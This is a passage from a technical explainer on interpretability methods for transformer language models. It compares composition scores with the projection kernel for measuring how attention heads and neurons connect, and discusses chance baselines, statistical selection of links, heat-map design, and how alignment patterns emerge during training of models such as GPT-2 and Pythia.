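$g_Q$ and $g_V$ are also 64 by 64, and a program can compute them once per head and reuse them for every pair. The denominator simplifies similarly, because $\|W_{QK}\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(g_Q g_K)$ and $\|W_{OV}\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(g_O g_V)$, with $g_K = W_KW_K^\top$ and $g_O = W_O^\top W_O$. The result is exact, and the most demanding step for each pair takes 1/144 as much computation as before. When a neuron reads from a head, the program first multiplies the neuron's read direction by $W_O^\top$, which leaves only 64 numbers.

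Wang scored every pair of heads in GPT-2 small in 0.1 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and every pair in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, in 14 seconds. Wang did this without building the full matrices, which for the larger model would have needed 137 gigabytes of memory, over four times what the card has. But shortcuts like this need careful checking. The error in Elhage and colleagues' first composition diagram came from a library they had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices.

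### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues compare only the subspaces that two heads use and ignore gains. Their measure, the projection kernel (PK), is based on principal angles, which extend the idea of an angle between two lines to two subspaces.

Take two subspaces of the same dimension $m$. Choose a unit vector in each so that the angle between the vectors is as small as possible. That angle is the first principal angle, $\theta_1$. Then repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen, until there are $m$ angles. Two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0, and the second is the ordinary angle between the planes. The projection kernel adds up the squared cosines:

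$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

PK runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $m$ for identical ones. If each subspace is spanned by some of the coordinate axes, PK is the number of axes they share. For heads in GPT-2 small, $m$ is 64.

A singular value decomposition gives the angles directly. If the columns of $U_r$ and $U_w$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $U_r^\top U_w$, and PK is the squared Frobenius norm of that matrix. For a query link, $U_w$ spans the columns of the writer's output matrix $W_O$ and $U_r$ spans the rows of the reader's query matrix $W_Q$. The calculation doesn't use the writer's value matrix or the reader's key matrix.

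PK is closely related to the composition score. The projection matrix $P = UU^\top$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and removes the rest, so it has $m$ gains of 1 and no others. Every gain share is then $1/m$, and the formula for $C^2$ becomes

$$C(P_r, P_w)^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{\mathrm{PK}}{m^2}.$$

So $\mathrm{PK} = \left(m\,C(P_r,P_w)\right)^2$. PK is the squared composition score of two components that use all their directions equally, multiplied by $m^2$ so that its maximum is $m$ instead of $1/m$.

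### One writer and two readers

The two scores can rank the same readers in opposite orders. For example, suppose a stream has four axes, $e_1$ to $e_4$, and a writer writes to $e_1$ with gain 3 and to $e_2$ with gain 1. Its squared gains are 9 and 1, so its shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Reader A reads $e_1$ with gain 3 and $e_3$ with gain 1. Reader B reads $e_1$ with gain 1 and $e_2$ with gain 3.

| Reader | Share on $e_1$ | Share on $e_2$ | Share on $e_3$ | $C^2$ | PK |
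|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$ | 2 |

Reader A shares only one axis with the writer, but it is the axis that both use most. Reader B shares both axes, so its PK is the highest possible, but it reads only weakly from the axis the writer uses most. Two randomly oriented components of this kind would average $C^2 = 0.25$ and PK = 1, so B's $C^2$ is below chance even though its PK is at the maximum.

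Both rankings are valid. The composition score measures how much of the signal the reader receives, and PK measures how much of the writer's subspace the reader can read. If the writer's input varies equally in all directions, reader A receives a much stronger signal than reader B. But A receives nothing that the writer puts on $e_2$, whereas B receives both parts of the signal at equal strength because its gains offset the writer's.

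### How the scores compare on real heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues first tried both scores on a small two-layer model without MLP layers. They picked the two clearest previous-token heads in the first layer and the two clearest induction heads in the second. For key links, PK was high when either previous-token head was paired with the clearest induction head, and low for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of those two pairs, and was relatively higher for many unrelated heads.

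In GPT-2 small they compared the scores over all 9,504 pairs of heads. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, was high overall. It collapsed when they kept only the pairs in the top 3% of either score:

| Link | All pairs | Top 3% of either score |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.885 | −0.251 |
| Key | 0.844 | −0.110 |
| Value | 0.866 | 0.186 |

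Part of this collapse comes from the selection itself. A pair with a middling PK enters the group only if its composition score is very high, and vice versa, which lowers the correlation. If both scores were normally distributed with an overall correlation like those in the table, the same selection would leave a correlation of roughly 0.2. The value links fit that figure, so they show no disagreement at the top beyond what selection produces. The query and key links fall well below it, so their two scores do pick out different pairs at the top.

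To see which score picks better links, Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the 20 strongest links of each type and compared them with the IOI circuit. Under PK, the strongest query links included those from the S-inhibition head 8.10 to the name mover 9.6 and to two backup name movers, 10.1 and 10.6, which matches the known circuit. The strongest key links ran from previous-token heads such as 4.11 to induction heads. Under the composition score, many of the strongest links involved early heads with no known role in the task, and fewer joined previous-token heads to induction heads. Many also spanned long distances, such as value links from layer 1 to layer 11. Yamagiwa and colleagues regard the long links as a drawback because they make the flow from layer to layer harder to see, but the links are not necessarily mistakes, since the residual stream allows heads that far apart to communicate.

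They also quantified the comparison. To the IOI classes they added the heads that behaved most like previous-token and induction heads, for a total of 36 annotated heads out of 144. Then they ranked all pairs by each score and measured how early the annotated heads appeared in the ranking. This measure, PR-AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be roughly 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads are annotated.

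| Measure | Query links | Key links | Value links | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Composition score from single matrices | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

PK was clearly the best measure for query and key links. For value links, it was barely better than a random ranking. Linear CKA did better, as did Procrustes similarity, which is based on how closely one matrix can match another after a rotation. The drawing showed the same weakness, since only one of PK's 20 strongest value links, from head 10.0 to head 11.3, joined two annotated heads. No measure was reliable for value links across models. Linear CKA was the best for them in BLOOM-560M, another small language model, but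 the composition score was the best in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

PK also had the highest average across the three types of link in both of those models. It averaged 0.268 in BLOOM-560M, compared with 0.141 for the composition score, and 0.251 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, compared with 0.190. All three models have fewer than a billion parameters.

Removing gains explains only part of PK's lead over the composition score, and how large a part depends on the model. The two scores also use different matrices. The composition score uses the combined matrices $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$, while PK uses only $W_O$ and one of the reader's input matrices. The third row of the table helps to separate the two effects because it applies the composition formula to the same single matrices as PK. Changing the matrices closes a little under a third of the gap between the two scores in GPT-2 small, about two thirds in BLOOM-560M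 (where the single-matrix version averaged 0.224), and about half in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (where it averaged 0.222).

The test is also fairly indirect. A score does well on it by ranking pairs of annotated heads highly, whether or not the two heads are connected in the circuit. Most of the heads in the original IOI circuit sit in layer 7 or later, so a score that favoured late layers would do well without detecting any particular link. PK misses some relationships that Yamagiwa and colleagues expected to find. The links from duplicate-token and induction heads into the keys of S-inhibition heads were too weak to appear among the top 30. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships outside the IOI task, and they suggest testing both scores on other known circuits.

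### The hub head 4.7

The PK drawing also revealed strong links between head 4.7, which is not part of the published IOI circuit, and many earlier and later heads. Its value matrix matched the outputs of the earlier heads, and its output matched the query, key or value matrices of the later ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues suspected that 4.7 was an identity head, one that attends mostly to its own position, and its attention patterns on actual inputs confirmed this.

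A head like this could act as a relay that reads what earlier heads wrote at a position and rewrites it in directions that later heads read. But the residual stream carries the earlier writes forward anyway, so later heads may not need the relay. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave this question open, and ablating 4.7 would be one way to answer it. At least one of the head's links is also strong when gains are included, since Wang's composition score for the link from 4.7 to the S-inhibition head 8.10 is far above chance. BLOOM-560M also has identity heads with many strong links, so the pattern seen in 4.7 is probably not specific to one model.

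### Whether gains belong in the score

Yamagiwa and colleagues object to the composition score mainly because a few directions with large gains can dominate it. For two heads, $C^2$ is a sum of $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ terms. Among the highest-scoring pairs, often all but the largest ten to a hundred terms were close to zero. The terms of PK declined more gradually. A high composition score may therefore reflect a match between a handful of directions and indicate little about how much the two heads overlap overall.

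They also object that the score depends on how one divides the virtual weights between the two components. For any invertible matrix $A$, $RW = (RA)(A^{-1}W)$, so replacing $R$ with $RA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the virtual weights unchanged but generally changes the score. This is true, but PK has the same problem. Suppose that a writer and a reader both use the direction $(1,1)$, so that $C$ and PK are both 1. Doubling the reader's weight on the first axis and halving the writer's leaves the virtual weights unchanged, but $C$ falls to 0.8 and PK to 0.64. Both scores are unaffected only when $A$ is a rotation.

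In practice, this problem arises in preprocessing. Folding layer normalisation into a reader's matrix changes its gains and usually tilts its subspace too, so a score that ignores the gains still requires a choice between raw and processed weights. A good argument for processed weights is that components never read the raw stream. Wang computes all scores after folding, and also removes from each writer the part of its output that layer normalisation would subtract before any component could read it.

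Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its composition score. In GPT-2 small, the norms of the QK matrices are largest in layer 0 and shrink with depth, while those of the OV matrices grow. For value links, pairs with larger norms tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.386. Yamagiwa and colleagues take this as a sign that the score is sensitive to the norms. Since size alone can't be the cause, heads with large OV matrices must also differ in their directions or in how they spread their gains, and a lower score for them may be correct.

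Wang's paper, which appeared seven months after Yamagiwa and colleagues' and cites it, treats gains as part of the channel. If a head hardly uses a direction, a reader that reads only that direction will receive hardly anything from the head, and a score should reflect that. PK gives the weakest of a head's 64 directions the same weight as the strongest. This equal weighting matters most in the QK matrix, where a low gain can mean that a key direction has no query to match it.

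An experiment on another kind of model, CLIP, which matches images with text, supports the view that gains matter. *From Weights to Concepts* interprets the singular directions of the OV matrices in CLIP's heads. The researchers multiplied the gains of directions relevant to an image classification task by larger factors than the others, never reducing any gain below 80% of its original value. This improved the model's accuracy on the task. The edit left every head's subspaces unchanged, so it would not have changed any PK score. The result shows that gains affect what a model does, but it doesn't show that a score with gains is better at finding connected heads.

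Wang did not test the two scores against each other. The composition score finds the best-known connection in GPT-2 small, since the previous-token head 4.11 has the highest key-link score of any writer for all five induction heads. PK's better results on the IOI heads are the only direct comparison so far, and they are partly due to the choice of matrices. For now it seems sensible to compute both scores and look closely at pairs that score highly on only one.

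### Weighting directions by the data

Neither score accounts for how much the model uses each direction on real text. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix equals the average squared length of its output when the input varies equally in every direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that a transformer's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The directions with the largest gains may not be the ones where the signal varies most.

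*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* deals with this by weighting directions according to the data. The researchers collect the vectors that enter a layer, subtract their average, find the perpendicular axes along which the vectors vary, and measure how much they vary along each one. They then scale the input side of each head's OV matrix by those amounts. This removes any axis along which the data do not vary, even if the head's gain there is large.

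They form $M^{\text{read}} = W^\top W$ and $M^{\text{write}} = WW^\top$ from the weighted matrix $W$. These matrices describe which directions a head reads from and writes to, and how strongly. To compare two heads, they put these matrices into the linear CKA formula in place of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$.

The researchers used this measure on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, in which several heads in the same layer attend to the previous token. They wanted to know whether these heads carry the same information. The directions the heads read were about as similar as those of random matrices weighted by the same data, or slightly less similar. The directions the heads wrote were about as similar as random ones, or slightly more. The researchers cautiously conclude that the heads mostly pick up different information, which might let the layer carry more from the previous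 token than a single head could.

This measures similarity, since it compares reading with reading and writing with writing among heads that work in parallel. Its denominator also suits similarity better than connection. Like any use of linear CKA, it gives a score of 1 to two components that treat every direction of the stream equally, whereas their composition score is no higher than chance. Wang prefers the composition score's result for a map of connections, arguing that a link should mean that a reader is tuned to a particular writer.

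The weighting itself would work just as well in a connection score. In the four-axis example, suppose the input the writer passes on to $e_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the input it passes on to $e_2$ has a standard deviation of 1. With gains of 3 and 1, the writer's outputs have standard deviations of 0.3 and 1, and its shares change from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.08 and 0.92. $C^2$ falls from 0.81 to 0.07 for reader A and rises from 0.18 to 0.83 for reader B, so B is now the better match by the composition score as well as by PK.

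A drawback is that the score no longer depends on the weights alone. Different texts produce different variation, so researchers would have to recompute the map for each collection of text. This dependence can also be an advantage. In a second analysis of the same layer, the researchers used only the tokens on which a mechanism for attending to punctuation and other text boundaries was active. The heads again read from fairly different directions, but this time they wrote to somewhat more similar directions than random matrices would.

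## Chance levels and the drawing of the heat map

A raw connection score means little by itself, because even two unrelated components overlap to some extent. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that heads already known to interact did not reliably have higher composition scores than random heads. Splitting the heads' matrices into single directions and scoring each one separately gave a much clearer signal. Before colouring a cell in a heat map, we need to know what score its pair of components would get by chance and how far the actual score is from that.

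### The score expected by chance

Take a writer and a reader, keep their gains fixed, and rotate one of them at random. $C^2$ is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the writer's directions and the reader's. After the rotation, each of the writer's directions is equally likely to point anywhere in the stream. Its squared cosines with any $d$ perpendicular axes always add up to 1, and no axis is favoured, so each squared cosine is $1/d$ on average. A weighted average of such terms is also $1/d$ on average, whatever the gains are. The projection kernel is a sum of $m \times m$ squared cosines, one for each pair of basis vectors, so

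$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PK}] = \frac{m^2}{d}.$$

In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$ and $m = 64$, the chance level is about 0.0013 for $C^2$ (about 0.036 for $C$) and about 5.3 for PK. In the example with four axes and two directions per component, the chance level is 0.25 for $C^2$ and 1 for PK, so reader A is well above chance on $C^2$ and exactly at chance on PK.

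### From scores to z-scores

Chance scores also scatter around their average, and how widely depends on how many directions the components use. Two random neurons have one direction each and may happen to point in similar directions. Two random heads have dozens, and their good and bad matches mostly average out. Wang gives the exact variance, which in terms of the gain shares $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ is

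$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\left(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right).$$

The sum of squared shares is 1 for a neuron and 1/64 for a head that uses 64 directions equally. When the gains are equal, multiplying the chance variance by $m^4$ gives the variance that Yamagiwa and colleagues derived for the projection kernel (PK). In GPT-2 small, the PK of two random subspaces has an average of 5.3 and a standard deviation of only about 0.11.

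The z-score is the distance from chance in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{C^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[C^2]}}.$$

The link from the hub head 4.7 to the S-inhibition head 8.10 has a z-score of 15.7. If the two heads were exactly perpendicular, their z-score would be −36. Their $C^2$ is therefore about 1.4 times the chance level, which makes $C$ about 0.043, compared with 0.036 at chance. The heads don't overlap much, but their z-score is high because chance scores for them hardly vary. Two neurons with the same $C$ would have a z-score of about 0.3.

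Rearranging the formula makes this clearer. Let $\hat G = R^\top R/\|R\|_F^2$ and $\hat H = WW^\top/\|W\|_F^2$. These matrices record which directions the reader reads and the writer writes, and how strongly. Then

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{(d-1)(d+2)}{2}}\;\cos\!\left(\hat G - \tfrac{1}{d}I,\; \hat H - \tfrac{1}{d}I\right),$$

where the cosine treats each matrix as one long list of numbers. The factor in front is about 543 in GPT-2 small, so a z-score of 2 requires a cosine of only 0.004. In Pythia-6.9B, whose stream is 4,096 numbers wide, the factor is about 2,900, and the same degree of match gives a z-score five times as high. A z-score therefore measures how confidently we can rule out a random orientation. It is a poor measure of how much one component could pass to another, and it is not comparable between models of different widths.

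### Seven models compared with chance

Wang computed z-scores for every possible link between heads in seven models. If the heads were randomly oriented, about 2% of links would have a z-score of 2 or more and about 2% would have one of −2 or less. The actual percentages were far higher:

| Model | Query links, above / below | Key links, above / below | Value links, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
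| GPT-2 small | 61 / 27 | 55 / 34 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 62 / 20 | 54 / 28 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 70 / 15 | 63 / 23 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48 / 33 | 40 / 39 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160M | 65 / 16 | 50 / 27 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 52 / 12 | 55 / 14 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50 / 10 | 84 / 4 | 31 / 50 |

Between 70% (Pythia-2.8B) and 89% (GPT-2 small) of head pairs were at least two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three types of link. Wang calls pairs that far above chance "super-coupled" and pairs that far below it "avoidant". In an avoidant pair, the reader's directions are closer to perpendicular to the writer's than random directions would be.

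In all seven models, more value links scored below chance than above it. This fits Elhage and colleagues' observation of little V-composition in their small models. Wang describes the low scores as active suppression but leaves the cause open. Training might keep heads from reading one another's output because that output would interfere with their own computation. Or heads might write mostly in directions that other components read, such as later queries or the unembedding. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

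All the components of a trained model share one residual stream, and its activity is concentrated in some directions. The alignment between almost any two components will therefore differ from that of two randomly oriented ones, whether or not one depends on the other. This difference does not show that most heads in a model are connected.

A comparison by Yamagiwa and colleagues supports this caution. They paired one head's query, key, value or output weights with another's in all 16 ways, measured how far the distribution of PK scores in GPT-2 small departed from the random one, and drew the results as a four-by-four heat map. The departure was large when an earlier head's output weights were paired with a later head's query, key or value weights, as one would expect if heads communicate. It was smallest when an earlier head's value weights were paired with a later head's output weights,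 a pairing that cannot carry information because the later head writes after the earlier one has read. Even there, the distribution differed noticeably from the random one. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore advise caution with significance tests based on random subspaces and recommend a baseline built from the observed weights.

Li and colleagues use two other baselines. One is an untrained model of the same shape, which shows what the architecture produces without training but is a weak standard for individual links. The other shuffles the heads within each layer and recomputes the scores, so every layer-to-layer block contains the same scores in a different order. The shuffle can test whether a particular grouping of heads is meaningful, but not whether the scores in a block are higher than chance.

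### Choosing which links to draw

On average, 47% of links between heads in GPT-2 small have a z-score of at least 2. A map showing all of them would contain over 13,000 links, too many to be useful. Wang instead draws links between pairs that stand out from other trained pairs of the same kind.

The comparison group for each link consists of links of the same type that span the same number of layers. For example, all key links from a head to another head three layers later form one group. GPT-2 small has 33 such groups, one for each combination of three link types and eleven distances. Wang separates the distances because nearby components have more directions in common than distant ones. Within each group, the score becomes

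$$z_{\text{group}} = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the group's scores from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the scores follow a normal distribution. Statisticians call a baseline like this an empirical null, because it comes from the data instead of from a theory of random directions.

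The median and MAD matter because the strongest links would distort an ordinary average and standard deviation. When Wang tried the ordinary versions, the estimated spread grew by up to five times and 61% of the selected links disappeared. The choice of robust measure made little difference. Another common one, based on the range of the middle half of the scores, selected 987 links, and all but one were also in the original selection.

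The next step is to set a cutoff. With 9,504 candidates per link type, a cutoff of 2 would let through more than 200 links of each type even if every group followed a normal distribution. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected links that belong to the ordinary population. It works as follows:

1. Convert each score into a p-value, the probability that an ordinary pair would score at least as high.
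2. Sort the $m$ p-values for a link type from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$.
4. Keep the first $k$ links.

Suppose 350 of the 9,504 key links pass. The largest p-value among them is then at most $0.05 \times 350/9{,}504 \approx 0.0018$. We would expect about 17 or 18 ordinary pairs (5% of 350) to reach that level by chance.

In GPT-2 small, this procedure selected 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate links, or 3.7%. The cutoffs for individual groups were between 2.8 and 3.2. In Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, about 115,000 of 1.5 million candidates passed, or 7.6%.

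The 5% limit depends on assumptions that hold only roughly. The ordinary scores must be close to normally distributed, and exceptional links must be rare enough not to affect the middle of the distribution. The standard guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or to depend on one another only in certain ways, but links that share a head can have complicated dependencies. Even if the limit holds exactly, it means only that at most about 5% of the selected links are unexceptional for their group, not that the rest carry information.

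Comparing links only with others of the same length also changes what the map shows about distance. In GPT-2 small, about 6% of head pairs one layer apart have at least one selected link, compared with 11% to 14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. Wang takes this as evidence of long-range communication, but the higher percentage means that more pairs stand out from the typical score at their distance, not that long links are usually stronger. If nearly all neighbouring heads had strong links, few of those links would stand out enough to appear on the map.

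In GPT-2 small, 42% of the links are clearly below chance when measured against random rotation, but only 28 links are exceptionally low when measured against their own groups, and almost all of these are value links. Low scores are so widespread in this model rather than limited to a few unusual pairs. The larger Pythia models have more exceptionally low links, with 5,229 in Pythia-2.8B and 4,179 in Pythia-6.9B.

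Wang doesn't use this selection for the embedding and unembedding matrices. Nearly every head reads the token embedding, so there is no large group of unconnected heads to compare with.

### Drawing the grid

A heat map of links between heads usually has one row per writer and one column per reader, sorted by layer and then by head number. For GPT-2 small, this gives 144 rows and 144 columns, or 20,736 cells. Information only moves to later layers, so only 9,504 cells, all above the diagonal, can contain a score. Another 9,504 pair a writer with a reader in an earlier layer, and the remaining 1,728 pair heads in the same layer, including each head with itself.

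Maps that include neurons need slightly different rules. In GPT-2, the MLP reads the stream after the heads in the same layer have written to it, so a head can feed neurons in its own layer. In Pythia models, the heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so a head can only feed neurons in later layers.

Impossible cells need their own colour, such as the grey Wang uses. If a program fills them with zeros, they look like pairs of perfectly perpendicular heads, which would be the strongest possible below-chance result.

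Sorting by layer makes it easy to see how far links reach, but it can scatter a group of related components across the grid. Sorting by group keeps them together. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) shows the same matrix both ways. The matrix contains correlations between the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream in the language model OLMo 3 7B, and its blocks are clear once the coordinates are sorted by community. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) combines a heat map with a dendrogram to show how far apart classes lie in a classifier's activations. However, an algorithm that looks for groups usually finds some, and placing their members side by side produces blocks even if the groups are weak. In a map of connections, sorting by group also scatters the impossible cells, which makes the direction of information flow harder to see.

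The choice of score affects the picture more than the order does. Li and colleagues plot the Frobenius norm of the virtual weights without dividing it by the norms of the two heads' matrices, and they sum the query, key and value scores. A bright cell can then mean either that the directions match well or just that the weights are large. Since these norms vary with depth in GPT-2 small, the map would show some change with depth even if all heads were equally well aligned. The type of link with the largest norms also dominates the sum. Li and colleagues found that maps of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which have the same number of layers and heads, differ in overall scale and in how scores change with depth. They conclude that the maps reflect what each model learned as well as its architecture. That is reasonable, since training also determines the size of the weights, but the difference may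 have little to do with which heads are connected.

Dividing by the norms removes the effect of size, but the map can still show either the composition score or its z-score. In a map of composition scores, pairs of heads that each use few directions tend to be the most extreme, because their chance scores vary most. A map of z-scores corrects for this but makes small, reliable differences look large, so it helps to report the composition score of any link that stands out on it.

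Most composition scores between heads are close to 0.036, so on a colour scale from 0 to 1 nearly all cells would look alike. A scale with white at chance, one colour above it and another below shows departures in both directions. A few extreme pairs can still stretch the scale until everything else looks pale. Capping the scale prevents this. Yamagiwa and colleagues similarly cut off their scatter plots at the 99.99th percentile.

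A grid of selected links avoids most of these problems but doesn't show how strong each link is. In the grid Wang drew for GPT-2 small, cells are darker where more of the three link types passed the test. At least one type passed for 717 pairs of heads, and more than one passed for 326 of those. Heads in layers 0 and 1 mostly appear as writers with many readers, and heads in middle and later layers mostly appear as readers. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a head in layer 0 has 132 possible readers and no earlier heads to read from, while the reverse is true in layer 11.

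Yamagiwa and colleagues draw the 20 strongest links of each type as arrows instead of using a grid. Keeping 10 gave a sparse diagram and keeping 30 gave a much denser one, and they expect the number to be harder to choose in larger models. Showing a fixed number of links makes the diagram easy to read but doesn't test whether the links are stronger than chance, because an untrained model would also have 20 highest scores.

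### The layer map of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so a grid of every component would have tens of thousands of rows. Wang therefore groups the components by layer, with separate groups for heads and neurons, and adds the token embedding, position embedding and unembedding. This reduces 633 million links to a 27-by-27 grid. The colour of each block shows the percentage of links with a z-score of at least 2 minus the percentage with a z-score of −2 or less. Red means more links are above chance than below, and blue means the opposite.

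The row for the token embedding is red throughout, so heads and neurons in every layer read its directions more than chance predicts. For neurons, the difference from chance rises from 8 percentage points in layer 0 to 88 in layer 11. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, which probably explains the rise. Components therefore write predictions in the same directions that represent input tokens, and late neurons may be reading those predictions.

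Far fewer heads read the position embedding more than chance would predict. Heads in layers 1 and 2 do, but almost all others, including those in layer 0, read it less than chance would predict.

Layer 0 heads have mostly below-chance links to heads in layers 1 to 7 and to the neurons in their own layer, but their links to heads in layers 10 and 11 and to the unembedding are strongly above chance. Wang concludes that layer 0 writes output for use at the end of the network. A simpler explanation may be that the embedding and unembedding share a matrix. Layer 0 heads read only token and position embeddings, and if their output stays in token directions, it will match the unembedding and any late head that handles predictions, whether or not those components depend on layer 0.

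Heads in layers 2 to 6 have many above-chance links to heads one to three layers later, which appear as a red band near the diagonal. Links among the heads of layers 7 to 11 are mostly below chance and appear as a blue block. But they include the IOI circuit's links from S-inhibition heads to name movers, such as the strong one from 8.10 to 9.6, so a blue block can still contain strong individual links.

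Subtracting the percentage of links below chance from the percentage above also hides links that are far from chance, because the two percentages can cancel out. Over all links between heads in GPT-2 small, 47% are above chance and 42% are below, so a single block containing all of them would have a value of 5 and look almost white, even though 89% of the links are far from chance. Adding the three link types together causes more cancellation, because query and key links are mostly above chance and value links are mostly below. Separate maps for the percentages above and below chance would avoid the problem.

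### Strong links between neurons that the layer map hides

The blocks for links between neurons are nearly white, partly because of the scoring method. Two random neurons are almost perpendicular, so even an exactly perpendicular pair has a z-score of only −0.7. No pair can reach −2, so these blocks could never turn blue. About 5% of random pairs would reach +2, which gives a block at chance level a faint red tint.

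A more important reason is that exceptional pairs are rare. GPT-2 small has 622,854,144 pairs in which one neuron could feed another in a later layer. For neurons, the composition score is just the absolute cosine. Wang counted the pairs above several thresholds and compared the counts with those expected for random directions:

| Cosine above | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
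| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | Practically 0 | 2,066 |

The 140,927 pairs above 0.20 are ten thousand times as many as expected by chance, but they are only about one in 4,400 of all pairs. That is too few to visibly change the colour of a block that averages over millions of pairs. The highest cosine in the model is 0.89.

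The neuron counts are stronger evidence of specific wiring than the percentages for heads. The typical spread of the neuron scores is within 3% of what random directions would produce, so most pairs of neurons look random and the exceptions stand out. The head scores, by contrast, differ from chance as a whole. Wang also found that strongly aligned neurons tend to be active on the same text. However, the cosines ignore sign, so the counts include both pairs in which the first neuron would excite the second and pairs in which it would inhibit it.

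Across the seven models, the number of neuron pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 ranges from 376 in GPT-Neo-125M to 6,001 in GPT-2 large. Pythia-6.9B has 1,837 among 133 billion candidate pairs. These counts are hard to compare across models because a fixed threshold is stricter in a wider residual stream, where cosines between random directions vary less. Their standard deviation is 0.036 in GPT-2 small and 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B.

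Wang computes the cosines for the 66 pairs of layers one at a time and keeps a histogram, the highest value and a list of the pairs above 0.5. A layer map coloured by the highest value or by the number of pairs above a threshold could show the strong links that the averaged map hides.

### How alignment develops during training

Newly initialised weights have no preferred orientation, so an untrained model should match the random-rotation baseline. Wang confirmed this for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, where only 2% to 3% of links were beyond two standard deviations on either side. The developers of the Pythia models also published copies saved during training, which show when the pattern in the finished models appears. The table gives the percentages of links above and below chance after various numbers of training steps, out of 143,000:

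| Model and step | Query links, above / below | Key links, above / below | Value links, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Pythia-160M, 1,000 | 73 / 0 | 61 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160M, 4,000 | 66 / 8 | 48 / 17 | 22 / 45 |
| Pythia-160M, 143,000 | 65 / 16 | 50 / 27 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 1,000 | 84 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 4,000 | 85 / 1 | 80 / 2 | 46 / 9 |
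| Pythia-2.8B, 143,000 | 52 / 12 | 55 / 14 | 27 / 50 |

Most query and key links rose above chance within the first thousand steps, less than 1% of training. Links below chance became common mainly after step 1,000, although 7% of the value links in Pythia-160M were already below chance by then. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of links above chance then fell from 84% to 52% for query links and from 56% to 27% for value links.

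The early rise probably doesn't reflect connections between specific components, because a reader that matches nearly all writers can't be tuned to particular ones. All components may first learn to use the same few important directions and only later divide the stream among themselves. The later fall in above-chance links and rise in below-chance links fit this idea, but the percentages don't prove it.

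*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) shows both changes in individual heads by tracking the K-composition scores between the heads of a small two-layer model during training. As the induction circuit formed, the scores rose between the heads that became previous-token heads and those that became induction heads. In later stages, the induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads fell. The connection became more selective, which an overall percentage would not show.

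Layers also begin to oppose one another fairly late. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports cosine similarities between the layers of OLMo 7B, averaged over a fixed text. After 5% of training, neighbouring layers showed no consistent negative values. By 21%, negative values had appeared in the middle of the network, and these later grew stronger and spread to more layers. Two OLMo 2 models developed the same way. The timing resembles that of below-chance links in Pythia, but a negative cosine means two layers point in opposing directions, whereas a below-chance composition score means a writer and a reader are unusually close to perpendicular.

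Whether the early rise lasts may depend on the architecture. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, followed six models from four families and compared the main directions in which neighbouring MLP layers transform the stream. In all six, neighbouring layers aligned early in training, and the alignment spread from the output back towards the input. The Pythia and BLOOM models kept this alignment in their weights, while OLMo-2 and TinyLlama gradually lost it.

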